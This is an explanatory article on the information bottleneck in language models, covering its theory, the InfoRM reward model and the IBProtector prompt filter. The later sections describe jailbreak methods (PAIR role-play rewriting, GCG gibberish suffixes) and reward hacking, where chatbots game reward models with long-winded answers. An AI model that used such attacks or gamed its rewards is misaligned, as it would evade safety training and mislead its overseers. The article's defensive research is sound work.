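# The information bottleneck in language models: jailbreak defence, memorisation and reasoning

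## What the information bottleneck says

The information bottleneck is a principle in information theory for deciding what a summary of an input, such as a recording or a piece of text, should keep. The best summary retains as much information as possible about a second quantity that one wants to predict from the input, and as little as possible about the input itself. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the principle with speech as a leading example. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but keeps all the information about the words.

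Early uses included grouping English words by meaning and classifying documents. Since 2024, researchers have applied the principle to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They have used it to filter hostile prompts, make models recite less of their training text, fine-tune models on familiar data, and improve or shorten the reasoning models write out before they answer. All of this work starts from the same two-term formula, which takes a little information theory to understand.

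### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

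Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose Y is the toss of a fair coin and X is a witness's report of it, correct nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

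The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters. If P is a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads three times in four, D(P‖Q) is 0.21 bits while D(Q‖P) is 0.19. The mutual information between X and Y is the KL divergence of their true joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. This link later makes the bottleneck trainable.

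### The objective

Tishby and colleagues point out that Claude Shannon's original theory dealt with sending messages and deliberately left aside what a message is worth to its recipient. Rate-distortion theory, the branch that deals with lossy compression, comes closer to accounting for that worth. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe a signal within a tolerated amount of error. But the measure of error has to be chosen first, and for speech nobody knows the correct one, because it depends on what listeners pick out of the sound.

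Tishby and colleagues replaced the error measure with a second variable. Write X for the input, Y for the target and Z for the summary, or representation. A representation is a rule, possibly a random one, that assigns each input x a value z with probability p(z|x). The bottleneck is the rule that minimises

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y)

The first part is the compression term, which penalises every bit that Z keeps about the input. The second is the prediction term, which rewards every bit that Z keeps about the target. The trade-off weight β is a positive number that multiplies the prediction term in this formula, so a larger β makes prediction matter more. If β were 0, only compression would count, and the best Z would not distinguish between inputs.

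Papers differ in which term they multiply by the weight β. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) multiplies the compression term by β, so its β is the inverse of the original one.

### Four prompts

Suppose a chatbot receives one of four equally likely prompts. Each has a topic, cooking or chemistry, and a wording, polite or blunt. Identifying the prompt takes 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the wording. Let the target Y be the topic.

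| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The topic | 1 | 1 | **−1** | 0.5 |
| The wording | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The score is the number of bits kept minus β times the number of useful bits kept, and a lower score is better. At β = 2, keeping everything scores 2 − 2 = 0 and keeping only the topic scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it is better to keep only the topic. At β = 0.5, keeping even a useful bit raises the score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is best to keep nothing.

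The table compares only four of infinitely many rules, but no other rule gives a lower objective than keeping the topic at β = 2 or keeping nothing at β = 0.5. Z comes from the prompt alone, so it cannot hold more information about the topic than about the prompt. The objective is therefore at least (1 − β)·I(Z;Y). At β = 2 this bound is −I(Z;Y), which cannot drop below −1 because the topic contains only one bit, and keeping the topic reaches −1. At β = 0.5 the bound is half of I(Z;Y), which is never negative, and keeping nothing reaches zero.

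The best summary switches from "nothing" to "topic" at β = 1 and stays the same for every larger β. At exactly 1, recording nothing ties with recording the topic, and with any rule that records the topic on a random fraction of occasions and leaves a blank on the others. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the input completely determines the target, as it does in many classification tasks. When they trained a network on images of handwritten digits and varied β, they got three kinds of summary: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and total collapse. The collapse came at a β of about 0.45 on their scale (about 2.2 on the original one), whereas the theory puts it at 1. They attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation. Squaring the compression term gave them a graded series of summaries, which the plain formula could not.

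When the target is noisy, the best summary becomes more exact gradually as β rises. If Y agrees with the prompt's topic only nine times in ten, an exact copy of the topic still retains 1 bit about the prompt but now carries 0.53 bits about the target. At β = 2 it scores −0.06. A copy with a deliberate error one time in twenty does better, with a lower score of −0.12.

For the general case Tishby and colleagues derived the form that the best rule must take:

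p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−β · D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

Each input x implies a forecast of the target, p(y|x), and so does each summary value z. The rule tends to assign an input to the summary value whose forecast is closest to its own, and β sets how strictly. Two cooking prompts imply the same forecast of the topic, so giving them different summary values would not improve the prediction. The KL divergence follows from the derivation as the natural measure of error between forecasts, and did not have to be assumed.

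The equation has the unknown rule on both sides, since p(y|z) depends on it, and one solves it by repeated updates. The updates converge, though not always to the best solution. They also need the full joint distribution of inputs and targets, which nobody has for language. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the objective to whole language models, with the next word or word fragment as the target, and notes that computing the ideal encoder ordinarily requires a large language model. Applications therefore use trainable bounds instead.

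### The ideal summary, and what it may see

The information bottleneck is meant to find a kind of summary that statisticians had already described, the minimal sufficient statistic. A summary Z of the data X is sufficient for Y if it retains everything X holds about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that a full copy of X passes this test trivially. A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary, so it draws the fewest distinctions. In the example of the four prompts, the topic is the minimal sufficient statistic. The full prompt is sufficient but not minimal, and the wording is not sufficient.

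According to *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions, and the bottleneck is a way to find approximate ones. In ordinary text, almost any change of wording slightly shifts the probabilities of what comes next, so an exactly sufficient summary would have to preserve almost every distinction. The bottleneck lets a summary drop distinctions that have little effect on the prediction, and β sets how small that effect must be.

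All of this assumes that Z is made from X, possibly with some added randomness, and depends on Y only through X. Formally, p(z|x,y) = p(z|x), which papers often draw as the chain Y–X–Z. Z and Y are therefore independent given X, so Z adds nothing about Y for anyone who already has the whole prompt. Z and Y can still be related, and in the example the best Z is Y. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then guarantees that Z carries no more information about Y than X does, and that I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z). The argument about the four prompts relies on this second bound.

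Tishby and colleagues note that the chain describes how Z is built and is not a model of the data. It differs from the claim that Y depends on X only through Z, which is false whenever Z has lost something relevant. The chain's assumption can also fail. If an annotator who has seen the correct answer picks which words of a question to keep, the selection can reveal the answer, and Z then holds information about Y that X did not contain.

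### From deep networks to language models

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep neural networks, which pass an input through a stack of layers, each computing a new list of numbers from the one before. They treated each layer as a Z and proposed describing it by how much information it retains about the input and about the correct label. Since each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier one loses. They also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation (good performance on unseen data), because estimates of information from a limited sample become less reliable as a representation becomes more detailed. This argument rests on a worst-case guarantee, which is weaker for detailed representations but does not prove that they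 generalise poorly. Researchers later disputed at length whether networks compress as they learn.

A language model is a deep network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden representation, for every token so far. Most current models are transformers, whose attention mechanism lets the computation for one token use the vectors of earlier tokens. The chain from layer to layer therefore holds for all the vectors at a layer together, not for one token's vector alone.

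The last step is simple enough to write down, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives it in full. The model takes the final hidden representation f(x) and multiplies it with a stored vector g(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The result is a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out the probabilities are. To write text, the model samples a token, appends it to what came before and repeats.

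Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set, such as medical images or examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program can check the answer and issue the reward, as in mathematics or coding, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), next-token training maximises the summed log-probability of text written by others, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maximises the average reward on responses the model samples. Developers also train models to write out intermediate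 steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before the final answer.

None of these objectives explicitly penalises information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes how a model's representations can depart from an optimal bottleneck both by discarding information relevant to the prediction and by retaining irrelevant information.

### Who decides what is relevant

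In a language model, X, Z and Y can stand for many different things. In *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the prompt as X, an extract from the prompt as Z and the expected response as Y, with a weight α on the compression term. In *Reasoning as Compression* (2026), Z is the reasoning trace, and the prediction term rewards the information the trace adds about the answer, given the question. That information would be zero under the original independence assumption, so this formulation departs from the original in more than its choice of variables. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) compress a model's final hidden representations and use the next token as the target.

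The formula takes the target Y as given, so the designer has to choose it. Tishby and colleagues said this explicitly in 1999: for a recording of speech, the target might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and that choice determines which features of the sound are relevant. In the example of the four prompts, if the wording becomes the target and β stays at 2, the result is reversed, and the same calculation keeps the prompt's tone and discards whether it concerned cooking or chemistry. No value of β can correct for a badly chosen target.

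Sometimes the training data determines which details count as relevant, which is easy to overlook. El Zein and colleagues want a model to stop reciting books, but next-token prediction alone does not make recitation irrelevant, because the exact wording of a memorised passage so far is what predicts its next token. They train their bottleneck on reasoning and instruction-following examples, and that choice of text, as much as the formula, determines which details the bottleneck keeps.

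## Turning the trade-off into a training loss

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the two mutual informations with bounds that neural networks can compute. Later work on language models mostly adapts their procedure:

1. Choose the input X, the target Y and the place where the representation Z will sit.
2. Build a network, the encoder, that turns each input x into a distribution p(z|x), and draw Z from it.
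3. In place of the compression term, use the KL divergence of p(z|x) from a prior, a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the input.
4. In place of the prediction term, use the log-probability that a second network, the predictor, gives to the correct target.
5. Set the trade-off weight and train both networks together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss.

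Alemi and colleagues maximise I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z), with β on the compression term, so a larger β means more compression.

### The two bounds

Both derivations use the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Write E for an average over the data and over the random draws of Z. The compression term is

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x) / p(z)]

The encoder supplies p(z|x). The difficulty is p(z), the average of p(z|x) over every possible input. Putting the prior r(z) in its place gives

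E[log p(z|x) / r(z)] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z))

The left side, the average KL divergence of the encoder's output from the prior, is easy to compute. Since the last term on the right cannot be negative, the left side is at least I(X;Z). Minimising the left side therefore lowers an upper bound on the information Z contains about the input.

For the prediction term, start from

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]

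Here p(y|z) is the best possible forecast of the target from Z, and computing it would again require an average over all inputs. With the predictor's forecast q(y|z) in its place,

H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)] = I(Z;Y) − E[D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))]

so the left side is at most I(Z;Y). The entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, and training can ignore it. What remains is the log-likelihood, which ordinary classifiers and language models already maximise.

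Both averages need examples of x, y and z together. Because the encoder sees only x, one can take a pair (x, y) from the dataset and draw z from p(z|x). This step relies on the assumption that Z depends on Y only through X. The loss for one example is then

−log q(y|z) + β·D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

### What a loose bound costs

The two equations also give the exact size of each error. The compression term overstates the information Z keeps about the input by D(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output. Suppose an encoder ignores its input and always draws Z from a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Z then keeps no information about the input, but the compression term is 4.5 nats if the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The term is therefore only an upper bound on the information Z keeps, so a small value proves that Z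 keeps little.

Training can remove that error by moving the mean to zero. Other mismatches are harder, because useful representations often form separate clusters, which a single bell curve fits badly. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) uses a separate learned distribution for each class and penalises only the information Z keeps beyond the class. Placing cats in one cluster and dogs in another then adds no penalty, whereas a single prior penalises the distinction. According to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), this flexibility may be one reason the method compared favourably with the original in experiments.

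The penalty also depends on the scale of Z. Doubling every coordinate of Z leaves the mutual information unchanged, because halving them recovers the original, but it changes the distance to a fixed prior. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) points out that the bound therefore constrains the size and shape of the representation as well as its information.

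On the prediction side, the error is the gap between the predictor's forecast and the best possible one. The witness's report of a coin toss, correct nine times in ten, carries 0.53 bits, but the estimate falls to 0.20 bits if the predictor gives the report only a 60% chance of being right. If the predictor cannot use some of the information in Z, keeping that information does not lower the loss, so training may discard it even when it is useful.

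This looseness can also help. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) compares representations that score equally under the exact objective. One might place inputs labelled "yes" near 0 and those labelled "no" near 1, while another alternates bands of "yes" and "no" along the line. Both can carry the same information, but a simple predictor can recover the labels only from the first, which therefore has a lower approximate loss.

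The inequalities hold for averages over the true distribution. On a finite training set, a predictor can memorise the labels and make the prediction term look better than it is. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) starts from the same two inequalities and adds a constraint that the estimated uncertainty about the target given Z cannot exceed the uncertainty without Z.

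### The price of a Gaussian

In the usual design, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z, which define a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The prior is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The charge for one coordinate, in nats, is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For a coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL divergence from a standard normal is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The mean's distance from zero contributes 0.5 nats and the narrow spread contributes 0.32. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero divergence, but it is pure noise, with the same distribution for every input. If the noise in each coordinate is independent, the divergences add, so 128 coordinates like the first would total about 105 nats.

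To train the encoder, one has to know how a small change in μ or σ affects the loss, and a bare random draw gives no way to calculate this. The solution is to draw a number ε from the standard normal distribution and compute

z = μ + σ·ε

If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and the draw is −0.4, then z is 0.8. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.004, so the effect of each on the loss is easy to work out. Computing z from μ, σ and a separate random draw is called the reparameterisation trick, and one draw per example gives a gradient that is correct on average. Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no such formula, so Liu and colleagues use a cruder substitute for the gradient in their prompt filter.

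### Why the encoder needs noise

Without noise, Z is an exact function of X, and a single real number can hold any amount of text in its decimal places. Dividing that number by a million makes it tiny but loses no information, because multiplying by a million restores it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but a hidden representation of 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each still has 65,536 bits of storage, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs at most about 17,000.

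Amjad and Geiger proved that for continuous inputs and several common types of network, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost all weights. Text is discrete, so the information is finite, but the exact objective is no easier to train on. If each of a million equally likely prompts gets its own vector, Z identifies the prompt and I(X;Z) is about 20 bits, whether the vectors lie far apart or almost coincide. I(X;Z) changes only when prompts start or stop sharing exactly the same vector. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the same difficulty in trained networks, which can encode a whole dataset in arbitrarily fine variations of a layer's output.

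With noise, nearby vectors become hard to tell apart, and the information falls smoothly as they move closer. An encoder could avoid this loss of information by spreading its means so far apart that the noise no longer matters, or by shrinking the noise. The Gaussian penalty discourages both, because its μ² term grows as the means move away from zero and its −ln σ² term grows as the noise shrinks.

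### Setting the weight

Alemi and colleagues tested a range of values for the weight β on images of handwritten digits, using a bottleneck of 256 coordinates. The network misclassified 1.13% of test images with β at 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose steeply when β exceeded about 0.01, because Z no longer held the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. When β was close to zero, the encoder shrank its noise until the network was almost deterministic, and the network overfitted the training images.

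They also put a bottleneck on top of an existing image classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes. At β = 0.01 the combined model reached 80.12% accuracy with an estimated 45 bits per image. At β = 0 the estimate rose to over 10,000 bits and accuracy fell to 78.87%. The original classifier scored 80.4%.

The bit counts show how loose the compression bound can be. Picking out one image from a million takes only 20 bits. If the 45 bits are the average KL divergence over the dataset, as the paper's method for the digits suggests, then at least 25 of them come from a mismatch with the prior, not from information about which image was the input.

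The ImageNet test also helps to separate the effects of noise and compression. An ordinary network with the same layers but no noise scored 78.75%, nearly the same as the noisy network with β at zero, so the gain of more than a percentage point appeared only when the compression penalty was added. The evidence on deliberately altered images is less clear. On the digits, the noisy networks resisted many such attacks even when β was almost zero and there was hardly any compression to explain it. Alemi and colleagues attribute this resistance to the mathematical form of their classifier.

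Amjad and Geiger argue that such methods succeed at least partly because of the noise and the substituted terms, since the exact objective could not have produced the same results. Compression may still help, but if an experiment adds noise, a prior and a compression penalty together, a better score is not enough to tell which of them helped. A useful control keeps the noisy layer and sets the compression weight to zero.

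### InfoRM: a bottleneck in the reward model

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer w to l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of w − score of l)))

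A lead of 2 points, for instance, means a probability of 88%.

The scores only approximate what people want. Annotators often favour detailed answers, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. The chatbot then becomes long-winded, and its scores rise while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking or reward overoptimisation.

To reduce it, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a Gaussian bottleneck inside the reward model. X is the pair of responses with their prompt, and Y is the human ranking. A language model encodes each response as a mean and a standard deviation for up to 128 coordinates, and a small network g turns the sampled vector z into a score. If w is the preferred response and l the other, the loss is

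−ln P(w preferred to l) + β·[D(p(z|w)‖r) + D(p(z|l)‖r)]

where the probability comes from the scores g(z) of the two responses and r is the standard normal distribution. Here β multiplies the compression term. The best results came with β at 0.1 and 128 coordinates, in both cases the largest of the values the authors list for their search.

Miao and colleagues started from a slightly different objective, which penalises only information about the responses beyond the ranking, I(X;Z|Y). To get a computable loss, they replaced this term with I(X;Z). The replacement is valid because I(X;Z) is never smaller than I(X;Z|Y) when Z depends on Y only through X. The two terms differ by I(Z;Y), which is at most 1 bit for a choice between two responses. The change is therefore small, though the loss now also penalises information that the model needs.

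This loss has no term for length. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps predict the ranking, so it is relevant under the formula. The bottleneck should drop length only if it adds too little to the prediction, beyond an answer's other features, to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. In the experiments, chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, on a wide range of datasets. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. But answers would also be expected to get shorter if InfoRM reduced reward hacking in some other way, since long and repetitive answers are a common symptom of it.

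### Results in simulation and with human data

Reward hacking is easiest to observe when the true preferences are available, so Miao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings, and in one version they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's score from the small model kept rising while its gold score fell, especially when some labels were wrong. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout.

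The standard remedy for reward hacking is to penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This distance is the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the current model and those of the model before reinforcement learning. In the simulation, a weak penalty helped, but a stronger one held back improvement. InfoRM did better at every strength tested.

Miao and colleagues then trained a chatbot of 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on real human preferences and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge its answers. On prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM version won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary version, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. Against an ordinary reward model with the KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. The margin was smaller against a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others, where it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%.

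InfoRM predicted human rankings about as well as an ordinary reward model on data like its training set, at 73.7% against 73.6%. It did better on unfamiliar data, scoring 46.9% against 40.6% on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. This fits the idea that a bottleneck discards features that work only on the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that InfoRM's advantage on those questions was only 0.6 points with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B.

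In their main comparisons, both papers test InfoRM against ordinary reward models, groups of reward models and the KL penalty. None of these baselines includes the same noisy layer with β set to zero, so the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from compression.

### A test for reward hacking

The bottleneck also gives a way to detect reward hacking during training. In 2025 Miao and colleagues collected responses that the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning and computed the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ (the spread in every direction) of their vectors in the bottleneck. For a new response with vector z they calculated the Mahalanobis distance:

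distance² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

This distance measures how far z lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. If earlier responses have a spread of 0.5 in some direction, a response 2 units from the mean in that direction is at distance 4.

If the earlier vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. The test flags a response when a distance at least as large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and it tracks the share of flagged responses during training. About 1% should be flagged even when nothing is wrong. In practice the threshold is less exact, because the method first filters the earlier responses to make them more nearly Gaussian.

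With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses rose sharply late in training, and these responses largely matched those that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. GPT-4 worked from a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, straying from the request, and wordy or repetitive text. The test therefore largely matches another model's judgement about familiar failures. In principle, it could also flag a good answer unlike any the chatbot had written before.

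The same distance can serve as a penalty. The 2025 version subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, so that the chatbot gains less from unusual responses. This turned out to matter on prompts that test harmlessness, where InfoRM alone did not reliably beat an ordinary reward model with the KL penalty:

| Chatbot | InfoRM alone: wins / losses | InfoRM with distance penalty: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
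| Llama2-7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone beat the same opponent with all four chatbots, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons and losing at most 15%. On harmlessness prompts, two of the four chatbots needed the extra penalty to win more comparisons than they lost. The bottleneck therefore reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

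### Five ways to place the bottleneck

InfoRM follows the 2016 procedure almost step by step. The methods in the next sections change more of it, including the form Z takes. In some, Z is a list of vectors inside the model, and in others it is human-readable text.

| Method | Input X | Bottleneck Z | Target Y | Where it sits | How it charges for compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBProtector | Prompt | The tokens it keeps | Expected response | In a small filter in front of the model | KL divergence of each token's chance of being kept from a fixed rate, 0.5 by default |
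| Nonparametric bottleneck | Text so far | Compressed final hidden representations | Next token | Between the model's last layer and its output | KL divergence from a prior over sets of vectors |
| IB-FT | Fine-tuning example | Hidden representations | Correct output | Inside the model during fine-tuning | Penalty on information kept about the input |
| IBRO | Question | Reasoning trace | Correct answer | In the text before the answer | Term based on the entropy of the trace's tokens |
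| Conditional bottleneck | Question | Reasoning trace | Answer, given the question | In the text before the answer | Improbability of the trace under a reference language model |

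## Filtering prompts to stop jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer anyway. It usually surrounds the request with other text, such as a story or a string of odd characters, that keeps the model from refusing. The information bottleneck seems well suited to this problem because a filter that discarded the surrounding text and kept the request might let the model recognise what it should refuse.

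Most of the tests below use two attacks, PAIR and GCG. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request, for instance as role-play, until the target model complies. The resulting prompt reads like ordinary prose. GCG uses numerical optimisation to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, and appends it to the request.

The first filters damaged prompts at random. *SmoothLLM* (2023) runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the outcomes. This helps against GCG because its strings are fragile. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of a string's length, or overwriting a patch of that size, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. RA-LLM is similar but deletes random tokens. Random damage is less effective against PAIR, since a story remains readable after losing a few letters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*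 (2024) therefore uses a language model to reword or summarise the prompt, which requires extra calls to that model.

Liu and colleagues built the filter IBProtector to learn which tokens in a prompt to damage. It appeared at NeurIPS in 2024 and was the first jailbreak defence based on the information bottleneck.

### How IBProtector works

1. A small language model, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, reads the prompt. An added output layer gives each token a keep-probability between 0 and 1, which depends only on that token and the ones before it.
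2. A random draw with that probability decides whether to keep each token. The draws form the mask, a list of ones and zeros.
3. A full stop replaces every masked token.
4. The chatbot, whose weights stay fixed, answers the altered prompt.

One published example is a trivia question about an American food made from small pieces of fried cornmeal bread. The filter cut one "cornmeal" to "meal", reduced "ingredients" to its last few letters and added full stops throughout the rest. The chatbot still correctly answered "hush puppies".

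The filter replaces tokens with full stops instead of deleting them because training needs a gradient at every position. During training, the filter makes an all-or-nothing choice to keep or replace each token when the answer is computed, and a smooth substitute for that choice is used to calculate how to adjust the filter. The procedure requires access to the chatbot's internals and a filter that splits text into the same tokens as the chatbot. Liu and colleagues outline a reinforcement learning version for closed models but did not test it.

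The training set has 1,200 prompts: 400 attacks made with PAIR, 400 attacks made with GCG and 400 ordinary trivia questions. Each prompt is paired with an expected response, the target Y, which is an answer for a trivia question and a refusal for an attack. The filter learns which prompts are harmful from these labels, so someone has to collect and label attacks before it can be trained.

If the target for every attack is the same refusal, an ideal bottleneck would keep only the fact that the prompt is an attack. It would give every attack the same summary, in effect acting as a harm detector. IBProtector can't do this because its summary must consist of the prompt's own tokens and full stops, so the chatbot must judge whether the prompt is harmful. Liu and colleagues describe the filter as highlighting the harmful part of a prompt, while the chatbot's safety training provides most of the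 defence. They expect a better-trained chatbot to make better use of the highlighted text.

### The loss

Write x for the full prompt, x̃ for the masked prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the expected response. The loss for one training example is

−Σ ln p(yₜ | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + Σ D(p(· | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)) + α·(mask penalty + λ·continuity penalty)

The first sum is the usual prediction term. The second measures how much the chatbot's next-token probabilities after the masked prompt differ from those after the full prompt. Without it, the filter might learn to recognise attacks itself and leave behind some unnatural pattern of tokens that happens to trigger a refusal. This half of the derivation holds because a KL divergence is never negative, so adding it leaves a valid, though looser, upper bound on the uncertainty about the response.

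On harmless prompts, both terms are low when the masked prompt gets the normal answer. On attacks they conflict, because the full prompt makes the chatbot comply. Suppose the full prompt gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, and treat all other words as a single alternative. If masking leaves the probability at 5%, the two terms add up to 3.0 nats for that word. At 90% the total is 2.5 nats, but it is lowest, about 1.5 nats, at roughly 40%, so the second term penalises a confident refusal. The conflict should fade after the opening words, since a model that has begun an apology tends to continue it whatever the prompt was.

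The continuity penalty is the average difference between the keep-probabilities of neighbouring tokens, and is meant to favour unbroken phrases. Because it is an average, it cannot exceed 1, while the mask penalty is a sum that can reach 69 nats for a prompt of 100 tokens, so at the default λ of 1 the continuity penalty can hardly influence the result. Changing λ made no significant difference in the experiments, and the published examples of masked prompts are still full of gaps.

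### Why the mask penalty does not measure compression

The remaining term is supposed to charge for information kept about the prompt. For a token with keep-probability π it is

π·ln(π/r) + (1 − π)·ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

This is the KL divergence between two coins, one that comes up "keep" with probability π and a reference coin that does so with probability r, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5 by default. The total penalty is the sum of these divergences over the prompt.

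| Keep-probability | Penalty in nats at r = 0.5 | Penalty in nats at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

At the default setting of r = 0.5, the penalty is the same for keeping a token with 90% probability as with 10%. It is also the same for leaving the whole prompt untouched as for replacing every token with a full stop, and it is lowest when each token has a 50% chance of being kept. The penalty therefore depends on how certain each decision is, rather than on how much of the prompt is kept. It pulls the average share of kept tokens towards one half, as strongly from below as from above. Dropping a token is penalised less than keeping it only when r is below 0.5.

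The penalty comes from GSAT, a method for graphs that Miao, Liu and Li (2022) set out in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. GSAT looks for the part of a graph that determines a label, such as the group of atoms that makes a molecule soluble. The penalty pushes the method to keep each edge at random, with probability r (0.7 by default), and the prediction term removes that randomness from the edges that matter for the label. Miao, Liu and Li chose a penalty that ignores size because they didn't want to assume how large the relevant part is. Performance dropped when they set the penalty's weight to zero, and dropped further when they took out the randomness.

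For a graph, the penalty is also a reasonable bound on information. If the nodes have no features, the list of kept edges fully describes the subgraph, so the mask contains the same information as the summary. In text, however, the mask records only which positions are kept, and the words at those positions add further information.

Liu and colleagues miss this difference when they derive the penalty in their appendix. They start with the standard variational bound, the KL divergence of the masked text's distribution from a prior over masked texts. They then replace the masked text with the mask, assuming that prompt, mask and masked text form a Markov chain in that order. In such a chain, the prompt would give no further information about the masked text once the mask is known. This assumption is false because the masked text copies the prompt at every kept position.

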